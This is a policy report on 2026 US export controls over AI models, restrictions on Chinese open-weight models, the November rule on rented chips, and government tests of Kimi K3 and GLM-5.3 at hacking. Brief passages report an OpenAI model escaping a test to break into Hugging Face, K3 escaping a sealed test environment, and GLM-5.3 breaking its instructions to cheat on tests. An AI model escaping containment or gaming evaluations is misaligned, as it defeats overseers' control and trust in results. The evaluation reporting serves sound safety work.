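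The main doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a user in Canada sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, the weights stay on the servers. BIS wrote in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to control it. The Senate had not passed the bill by late November.

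Under a separate doctrine, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has required the technology itself to be revealed for a deemed export to occur, and a Claude user never sees the weights, the design or the code.

The government might reply that a foreign laboratory with access could distil the model. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a finished program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do. The regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein offers a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers about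 cyberattacks. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves, including every harmless use.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as a precaution, arguing that officials who suspect a serious leak should stop it first and settle the technical facts later. The policy is reasonable in an emergency, but this argument doesn't show whether the law allows it.

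The courts may not answer that question soon either. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Legion then had much less to ask a judge to stop, and Commerce remained free to impose such controls again.

### Why published weights mostly escape

Export law fits weights much better than remote access, because anyone who receives the weights has the model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for these powers. But this holds only while the weights are private. Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes software already widely available to the public, and a letter under section 744.22 can apply only to items that the regulations cover. Once a developer has posted weights for anyone to download, BIS can no longer require a licence to export them. The Harvard essay links the exclusion in section 734.7 to the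 constitutional protection of free speech.

Controlling the export of public weights also faces a practical obstacle. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as serial-numbered goods that inspectors can track. Claude had a different kind of chokepoint, because every request went through Anthropic or a cloud company it had authorised. A model with public weights may have thousands of independent operators, many of them unknown.

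The government would have its best chance to control an open-weight model before publication. If an American company were preparing to release a powerful one, BIS could in principle require it to get a licence first. Nobody has tested this, and the company would probably challenge the requirement on free-speech grounds. The White House has shown little interest in pursuing this. Its framework for reviewing new models is voluntary and covers closed models, and it states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

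The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also exempted published weights. It would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold South Korea later adopted. The rule covered the transfer of copies of the weights, for instance to a data centre abroad, and would not have stopped foreigners from using Claude over the internet. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, though formal repeal took longer.

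American law is therefore toughest on the models that are easiest to control. In June the government shut down Fable 5, which its developer could still monitor and repair, but did nothing about Kimi K2.7, which could write the same exploit. Liccardo and his colleagues asked Lutnick about this, including whether open-weight models had the same capability. The order's defenders can fairly say that Fable 5 was much stronger, so a wider jailbreak would have been more dangerous. This argument will weaken if open-weight models catch up.

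### What the episode adds to the case for national models

Axios reported that the shutdown caused uncertainty among American allies and weakened their cyber capabilities. Foreign customers lost the models without warning because of a dispute they had no part in, and when Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first.

The order makes Microsoft's and Amazon's promise to fight any suspension in court less reassuring in Europe, because a lawsuit may eventually restore a service but won't keep it running in the meantime. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but still complied within hours. Legion took eleven days to sue, and the controls ended before any ruling.

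Indian companies have a lot at stake too. Tata Consultancy Services has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to find every internal tool that depended on the two models, because some tools switch automatically to a developer's newest model and would have stopped working when access was suspended.

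The arguments for national models in Korea and the Gulf predate the June order, which added a real example of foreign users losing access to a closed American model overnight.

The order would not have affected a Korean ministry running a national model such as K-EXAONE on its own servers. This is a benefit for any service that must not stop.

Most of Anthropic's foreign customers, though, could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both stronger than any model made in Korea or Abu Dhabi. That option works only if the US government acts against one company at a time, and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that it might not. If every leading American service became unavailable, the strongest substitutes would be Chinese open-weight models, which are free to download. A national model makes most sense for a government that won't trust Chinese models either. The organisations that lost Mythos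 5 had no substitute, since they wanted it for hacking skills that no national model had.

A country with its own national model also still depends on chips. BIS can send an "is informed" letter to Nvidia, as it can to Anthropic. Such a letter could stop the next delivery of chips and prevent the training of the next model, though it wouldn't switch off chips already in a Korean data centre. If the model runs in an American company's cloud, the US government may be able to interrupt it much sooner.

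A government that mainly fears another order like the one in June 2026 could therefore protect itself quite cheaply, without training its own model. It could download a good open-weight model, test it on the services that matter most and keep enough hardware ready to run it.

### The case for restricting Chinese models

While export law was being stretched to keep American models in, other officials wanted to keep Chinese models out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four ideas that the administration considered in 2025:

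- Commerce could put Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it.
- The National Security Agency and a White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese laboratories.
- An executive order could allow American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models.

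Officials who opposed regulation stopped all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, when Kimi K3 revived the debate.

The fullest case for restrictions is in a joint investigation published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that spread through rural America despite official warnings, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. They think models will be even harder to remove. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn where the model came from.

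This argument about tracing is the chairmen's strongest. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's models in customer support, which means many people already rely on Chinese weights without knowing it. If a hidden flaw were found in one of these models, nobody could list the affected products.

The comparison with Huawei is weaker on dependence, because a phone network needs parts and updates from its manufacturer, while a downloaded model works without further help from Moonshot. The committees answer that licence terms are already getting stricter and that replacing a model can take months. But that is a commercial cost, and much smaller than the cost of removing phone masts.

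The chairmen also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This is a serious danger, but a ban on American use would barely reduce it, because criminals would ignore the ban and it would not apply to attackers abroad.

### Enforcement, cost and free speech

A ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason as export controls. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would apply to an American company running a model on its own servers, a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A government could police large cloud companies fairly easily but would struggle to find a private copy of a model under another name.

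American users would also pay more. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote in July that a ban would act as "a tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors could still use the cheap models. They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed a similar letter. All three have a commercial interest because they sell hardware or cloud services for running these models. Closed developers have one too, since they would gain from a ban. Sacks accuses the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

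Defenders sometimes need open-weight models too. When an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines.

The constitutional objection to a ban is that publishing and downloading files is a form of speech. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an outright ban could fail on those grounds, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Commerce's supply-chain powers look like the most natural basis for a ban because they cover technology entering the country, but the Harvard essay notes that they derive from an emergency-powers law that forbids controls on "informational materials". A court might well decide that published weights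 count as such materials.

Chan and Daniel Remler of CNAS prefer procurement rules and published findings about security risks. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests requiring every model, American or Chinese, to pass safety tests before it enters the market. This would be fairer than a ban based on nationality and would address dangerous capabilities directly, but it would still bind only the companies that offer a model openly.

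### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

By early December the United States had restricted government use of Chinese models but not private use. The Department of Homeland Security signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July and published it in October. It requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors who find such a product in their government work must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued narrower orders.

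Several of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's app and online service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) lists the storage of data in China, the collection of personal details and flaws in the iPhone app. None of these applies to weights that an agency runs on its own servers. The department also said that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and that concern would apply to those weights.

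The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House committee approved in September, is the proposal closest to a labelling scheme. It would promote American open models and require the Commerce Department to report publicly on the use, cost and risks of models from foreign adversaries. Global Times' *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. Under the bill, Americans would remain free to use the foreign models covered by the reports.

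The November report from the two House committees goes further, recommending that the government ban all Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Private companies outside these areas could keep using Chinese models.

There have been more threats to use the Entity List than action. In late July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) called it almost certain that the administration would add some Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had added none of the open-weight developers over distillation. One reason may be that China controls rare-earth minerals and could withhold them in retaliation. Listing might also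 achieve less than its supporters expect, since Americans can still download models from Zhipu, which is already on the list.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its new members take their seats in January 2027 will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were concentrating on chips instead, and hoped to add tighter controls on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill.

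## The November 2026 US rule on rented AI chips

On 16 November 2026, before Congress acted on chips, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power in other countries. It took effect three days later. The rule matters for open-weight models because Chinese companies make the strongest ones and have come to depend on rented chips to train them.

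### How renting became a way round the controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In October 2023 BIS also began requiring a licence for chips sent anywhere else "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the wording did not make clear whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that rented time on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. A Chinese developer could send its training data to a data centre there and collect the finished weights over the internet without any chip entering China.

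BIS's earlier guidance on cloud services also covered rented computing power, which gave companies reason to think renting was legal, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026, BIS said in new guidance that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026).

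Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres now supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies (*Jensen Huang is back*, The Straits Times).

### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million units of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

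The rule gives a customer the nationality of its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance counts as Chinese. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply when a company from another country rents the chips but trains a model for a Chinese company or provides one to it. Read literally, the rule could cover a developer in Abu Dhabi that publishes its model's weights, since Chinese companies can download them. BIS probably didn't intend this, because the rule would then cover most large open-weight projects outside the United States.

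Sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. An operator that later starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies also needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions.

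The rule exempts computing power used only for recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to rank products and posts. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction seems to require a licence for these systems after 90 days.

BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries where advanced chips already need a licence regardless of the customer. Companies with an American parent are exempt in the five new countries if the seller files monthly reports. BIS threatened import restrictions and stricter export terms for governments that tolerate evasion.

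The rule's largest omission is data centres inside the United States. The chips in them have not been exported, so the rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting them. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Chinese companies are already looking for ways to access American and European data centres through local entities without obvious ties to China.

The rule also formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removes the export category for the weights of closed models. BIS could still try to restrict a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

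### Doubts about the legal basis

The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write. WilmerHale interprets the statement in the press release as a sign of disagreement inside the government. BIS had earlier supported the bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests it thought it needed new powers.

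BIS avoids this difficulty by regulating what happens to the chip. It says that switching a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer", which needs authorisation. The argument is fairly strong for chips that haven't been sold yet, since BIS has long set conditions on what buyers may do with exports. It is weaker for a chip that has been in the same rack in Malaysia for a year.

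BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocks the claim as retroactive. Nvidia seems to have anticipated the risk. Earlier in November it told data centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

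### How much computing power the threshold allows

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Dividing 12 million by that figure gives roughly 760 chips. National Law Review calculated the equivalents for newer chips:

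| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice the new threshold to a customer each year without a licence. Each team in South Korea's contest has about 1,000 B200s, or three times the new threshold.

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is enough to train a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters on about 32 trillion tokens. In practice, chips reach perhaps 40 percent of their rated speed during training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. The calculation for 758 H100s is then:

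- Speed: 758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- Time: 2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 6.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 770 days.

No developer would spend more than two years on one training run when rivals release models every few months. The threshold therefore makes it impractical to train a model of this size at one rented site without a licence.

The estimate is rough. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length halves. A developer that could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic would need only about a year. But the estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs, which can take a lot of computing power before the final run begins.

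It also assumes the developer has no other chips. A Chinese company could do the longest stage of training at home and use rented chips for experiments or to generate training data. It could rent just under the limit at each of several large, unconnected data centres. The data centres would count as a single site if the company joined them for one training run, but not if it ran separate jobs at each.

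The same 758 chips could still train a smaller model like the K2 Horizon flagship, which has 23 billion active parameters, in three to four months.

### Evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers

Chinese founders have said for some time that they lack chips. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that the shortage put China two years behind the United States. Tang Jie, who co-founded Zhipu, said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed. Founders raising money have a reason to stress what they lack, but telling investors that they are two years behind also makes their companies look weaker.

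The new rule has made the shortage worse. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay his company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

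Zhipu is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the gap between its major releases from six months to more than a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*.

Moonshot's warning implies an unusually large loss. If a company lost 30 percent of its computing power and changed nothing else, six months of work would take about eight and a half months. The time would double only if the company lost half its computing power. Moonshot may depend on foreign data centres more than most Chinese companies do, or it may be describing the worst case. Zhipu's delay is also hard to attribute to the rule alone, since Chinese companies were already struggling to find enough capacity abroad before the rule came out.

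Direct purchases from Nvidia are unlikely to make up the difference soon. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for selling chips such as the H200 to China case by case. But by November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 there.

### Efficient designs, smuggling and Chinese chips

Chinese developers have become good at reaching a given level of ability with less computing power, for example with mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3. This doesn't necessarily help them catch up, because they publish many of their methods, and an American company with twenty times as many chips can copy them. But for the risks of open weights, the level of ability a developer can reach matters more than who is ahead, because a model that can help a criminal break into a hospital's systems is dangerous even if better models exist.

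China also has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though industry insiders told Hindustan Times that these fall far short of what training requires. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company called Megaspeed, and says that some of those chips may have ended up in China. The new customer checks could make such diversion harder, but smugglers can lie about who rents the chips, as they already do about where the chips are going.

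The rule's long-term effect depends most on Chinese chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of theirs. These orders will give Huawei and its Chinese competitors money and experience they might not otherwise have had.

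People familiar with DeepSeek's plans told Hindustan Times that the company has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 performs well, it will be the best evidence yet that a Chinese developer can train a leading model without Nvidia chips.

Even so, one success wouldn't solve the supply problem, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips to meet demand. China is also at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to Hindustan Times. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by Samsung or Taiwan's TSMC.

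The controls will probably slow Chinese developers for the next year or two. Their effect in five years is much less certain, because they also push Chinese companies to buy the domestic chips that could make the controls irrelevant.

### What chip controls can do about open weights

Chip controls can delay new open-weight models, but they can't recall those already released. The November rule also barely affects who can run a released model. Its limit applies only to customers from China and other embargoed countries, so an Indonesian bank or a European criminal group can still rent as many chips as it can pay for. Even a Chinese company can rent up to 222 B300s at one site without reaching the threshold. That is enough for 27 eight-chip servers, each holding a full copy of Kimi K3, and someone who wants to misuse the model may need only one server.

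A delay can still be useful. If Chinese releases slow down while American ones don't, more time will pass between a closed American model first showing a dangerous ability and an open-weight model making it available to everyone. Software companies could use that time to repair flaws that the closed model found. The delay won't help if they don't make those repairs, or if a developer in another country publishes a similarly capable model first.

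The rule could also change what Chinese companies choose to publish. A chip shortage strengthens the case for letting foreign hosts serve their models, but it also makes each model more expensive to develop, which gives them more reason to charge for it. If the shortage lasts, more companies may copy Kimi K3's licence.

### The Gulf, Korea and Singapore

The United Arab Emirates keeps most of its privileges. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a group that includes close American allies and let two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027. After that, they must be US companies or ask BIS for an opinion. BIS didn't explain in the July rule what becoming a US company involves, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). Most other chip shipments to the Emirates need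 a licence, which BIS will normally grant.

Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that these privileges don't override the new limit on Chinese customers. G42 could rent Chinese companies only about 220 of the 35,000 GB300 chips in its 2025 authorisation before it needed a licence. The limit closes off a potentially large market for Gulf data centres. It also applies in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which still need licences for advanced chips.

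South Korea is not among the roughly 45 countries where every advanced chip needs a licence. It can import the 10,000 chips for its planned frontier programme without one, provided that the data centre doesn't rent too much to Chinese companies. Korea loses little from the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Export Compliance Daily, the rule would have given favourable treatment to companies from Korea and 17 other countries and territories, but BIS never enforced it. The restrictions on chip designers affect Samsung, which may lose some Chinese orders.

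Slower Chinese releases would make it easier for Korea's frontier programme to match China's best open models, but the many Korean developers who build on Qwen would wait longer for a better base model.

Singapore has more at stake than Korea. Its national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and the country now needs American approval to import advanced chips unless the recipient has an American parent company. The rule lets the Commerce Secretary add other countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. A national AI programme could therefore lose easy access to chips because of what other companies in the country have done.

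## The UK and US tests of Kimi K3

Delaying an open-weight model is more useful when the model is close to being dangerous. In July 2026 two government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how close Kimi K3 was to being dangerous at hacking. They published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it released the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, but much worse than the best American models.

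### Exploits and a simulated network attack

The testers used ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, to see how well K3 writes exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in software. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model gets a faulty copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can.

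Each flaw is worth up to 16 points, and a model earns some of these points just for reaching the faulty code or crashing the program. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 scored 32 percent, an average of about 5 of the 16 points per flaw, and never achieved arbitrary code execution.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores:

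| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score (%) | 32.2 | 24.4 | 76.2 |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

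Ten attempts are too few to show how often K3 would succeed. Its true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since a full-length attempt with GLM-5.2 cost AISI only about $46. Against a real company, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers didn't penalise actions that would have set off an alarm.

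K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. In a separate test, the American company Frontier Security found that K3 could escape a sealed-off test environment built with AISI's free software, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### How far to trust the scores

CAISI also rates models on a single scale of hacking ability. Its method estimates how difficult each task is and how able each model is, drawing on item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 400 points higher should solve it ten times out of eleven.

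CAISI based K3's rating only on ExploitBench results, whereas other models' ratings draw on more tasks in more areas of hacking. K3's rating therefore has a wider margin of error. It would also be too low if K3 is better at attacking networks than at writing browser exploits.

K3's weights weren't out yet, so the institutes had to use the version Moonshot hosted, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their tests. By contrast, CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 and run it on its own servers.

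The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but a criminal who buys access to Claude can't switch those safeguards off. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and the American models was therefore smaller than the table suggests, and K3 may have been more useful for requests that the American filters block.

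K3 also scored not far below some models that were already on general sale. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1, again without their outer safeguards. But differences of a few points mean little, because GLM-5.2 itself scored 21.4 in that report and 24.4 in the joint assessment.

### GLM-5.3 and a misleading first result

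GLM-5.3 soon overtook K3 as the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Zhipu launched it on 14 August, and CAISI ranked it first among open-weight models on 17 September, according to Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Japan's AI Safety Institute at first got the opposite result. On 2 October it had reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, which averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) explains that the score was low because GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks.

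The institute changed three settings, which controlled whether a model used its reasoning mode and could see its own earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points and GLM-5.2's to 3.37, compared with 5.22 for Claude Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's top level on eight flaws, GLM-5.2 on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The institute doesn't know which of the three changes had the largest effect.

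A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially if anyone can download the model and keep changing the setup. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its setup to them, so K3's score of 32 percent is best treated as a minimum.

Scores can also be too high. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out some multistage attacks but in separate tests broke its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so a model may have read about them in training, and success doesn't show that it could find a new one. It also tests V8 alone, without the other protections in Chrome that an attacker would have to get through.

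Still, several testers agree that GLM-5.3 is much stronger than earlier open-weight models. Anthropic ran ExploitBench 410 times with each of two models. GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, did so in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also found the two models close. It scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent and GLM-5.3 at about 61 percent, though it counted the best of three attempts for GLM-5.3.

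### Measuring the lag in months

Researchers try to estimate how long a hospital has before criminals can download a model as good as today's best closed one. Benchmark scores don't measure this delay, so researchers find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and count the time between the two releases.

AISI made this comparison in July 2026 with 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some a data analyst might manage to others that normally need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which gives a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months combines these results. For open-weight models released between January and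 September 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

The estimate describes the best open-weight model, and others can be further behind. In the network attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives less weight to its network results because it has fewer of these tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

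Other researchers use the same basic method with different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general index and has a separate one for hacking, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the longest tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at least half the time. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports the result and notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models. The engineer Sebastian Raschka used a single, unchanging version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company often changes its main one. Head Topics summarises his results.

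| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Network attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Best available | 4.4 |
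| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch's October figure for the lag in hacking is more than twice Raschka's December figure for general ability. Timing explains part of the difference. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, then shrinks. An estimate made on a release date will therefore show a shorter lag than one made a month later, if no stronger open-weight model has come out in between.

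The two estimates also concern different models and abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in hacking and six months overall, so open-weight models are not always further behind in hacking. K3, however, is further behind in hacking. Raschka puts it 95 days behind in general ability at release, but on ExploitBench it scored below GPT-5.5, released in April. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters kept advanced hacking out of any Claude answers Moonshot used for training. Whether or not that is the reason, a developer's choice of training material can change the lag in hacking from one model to the next.

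The choice of closed models matters too. Raschka counts only those the public could use. That is sensible for a business choosing a supplier, but it leaves out Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. An assessment of hacking risk should include Mythos Preview, because it showed in April what open-weight models might soon be able to do.

Private tests tend to give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months on those with secret questions, but four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the answers can end up in its training data by accident. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it checked Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75 against 87 for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in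 which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 42 against 61, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6.

All these estimates use the best open-weight models, which most people can't run at home. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A hobbyist's lag is therefore longer than four months.

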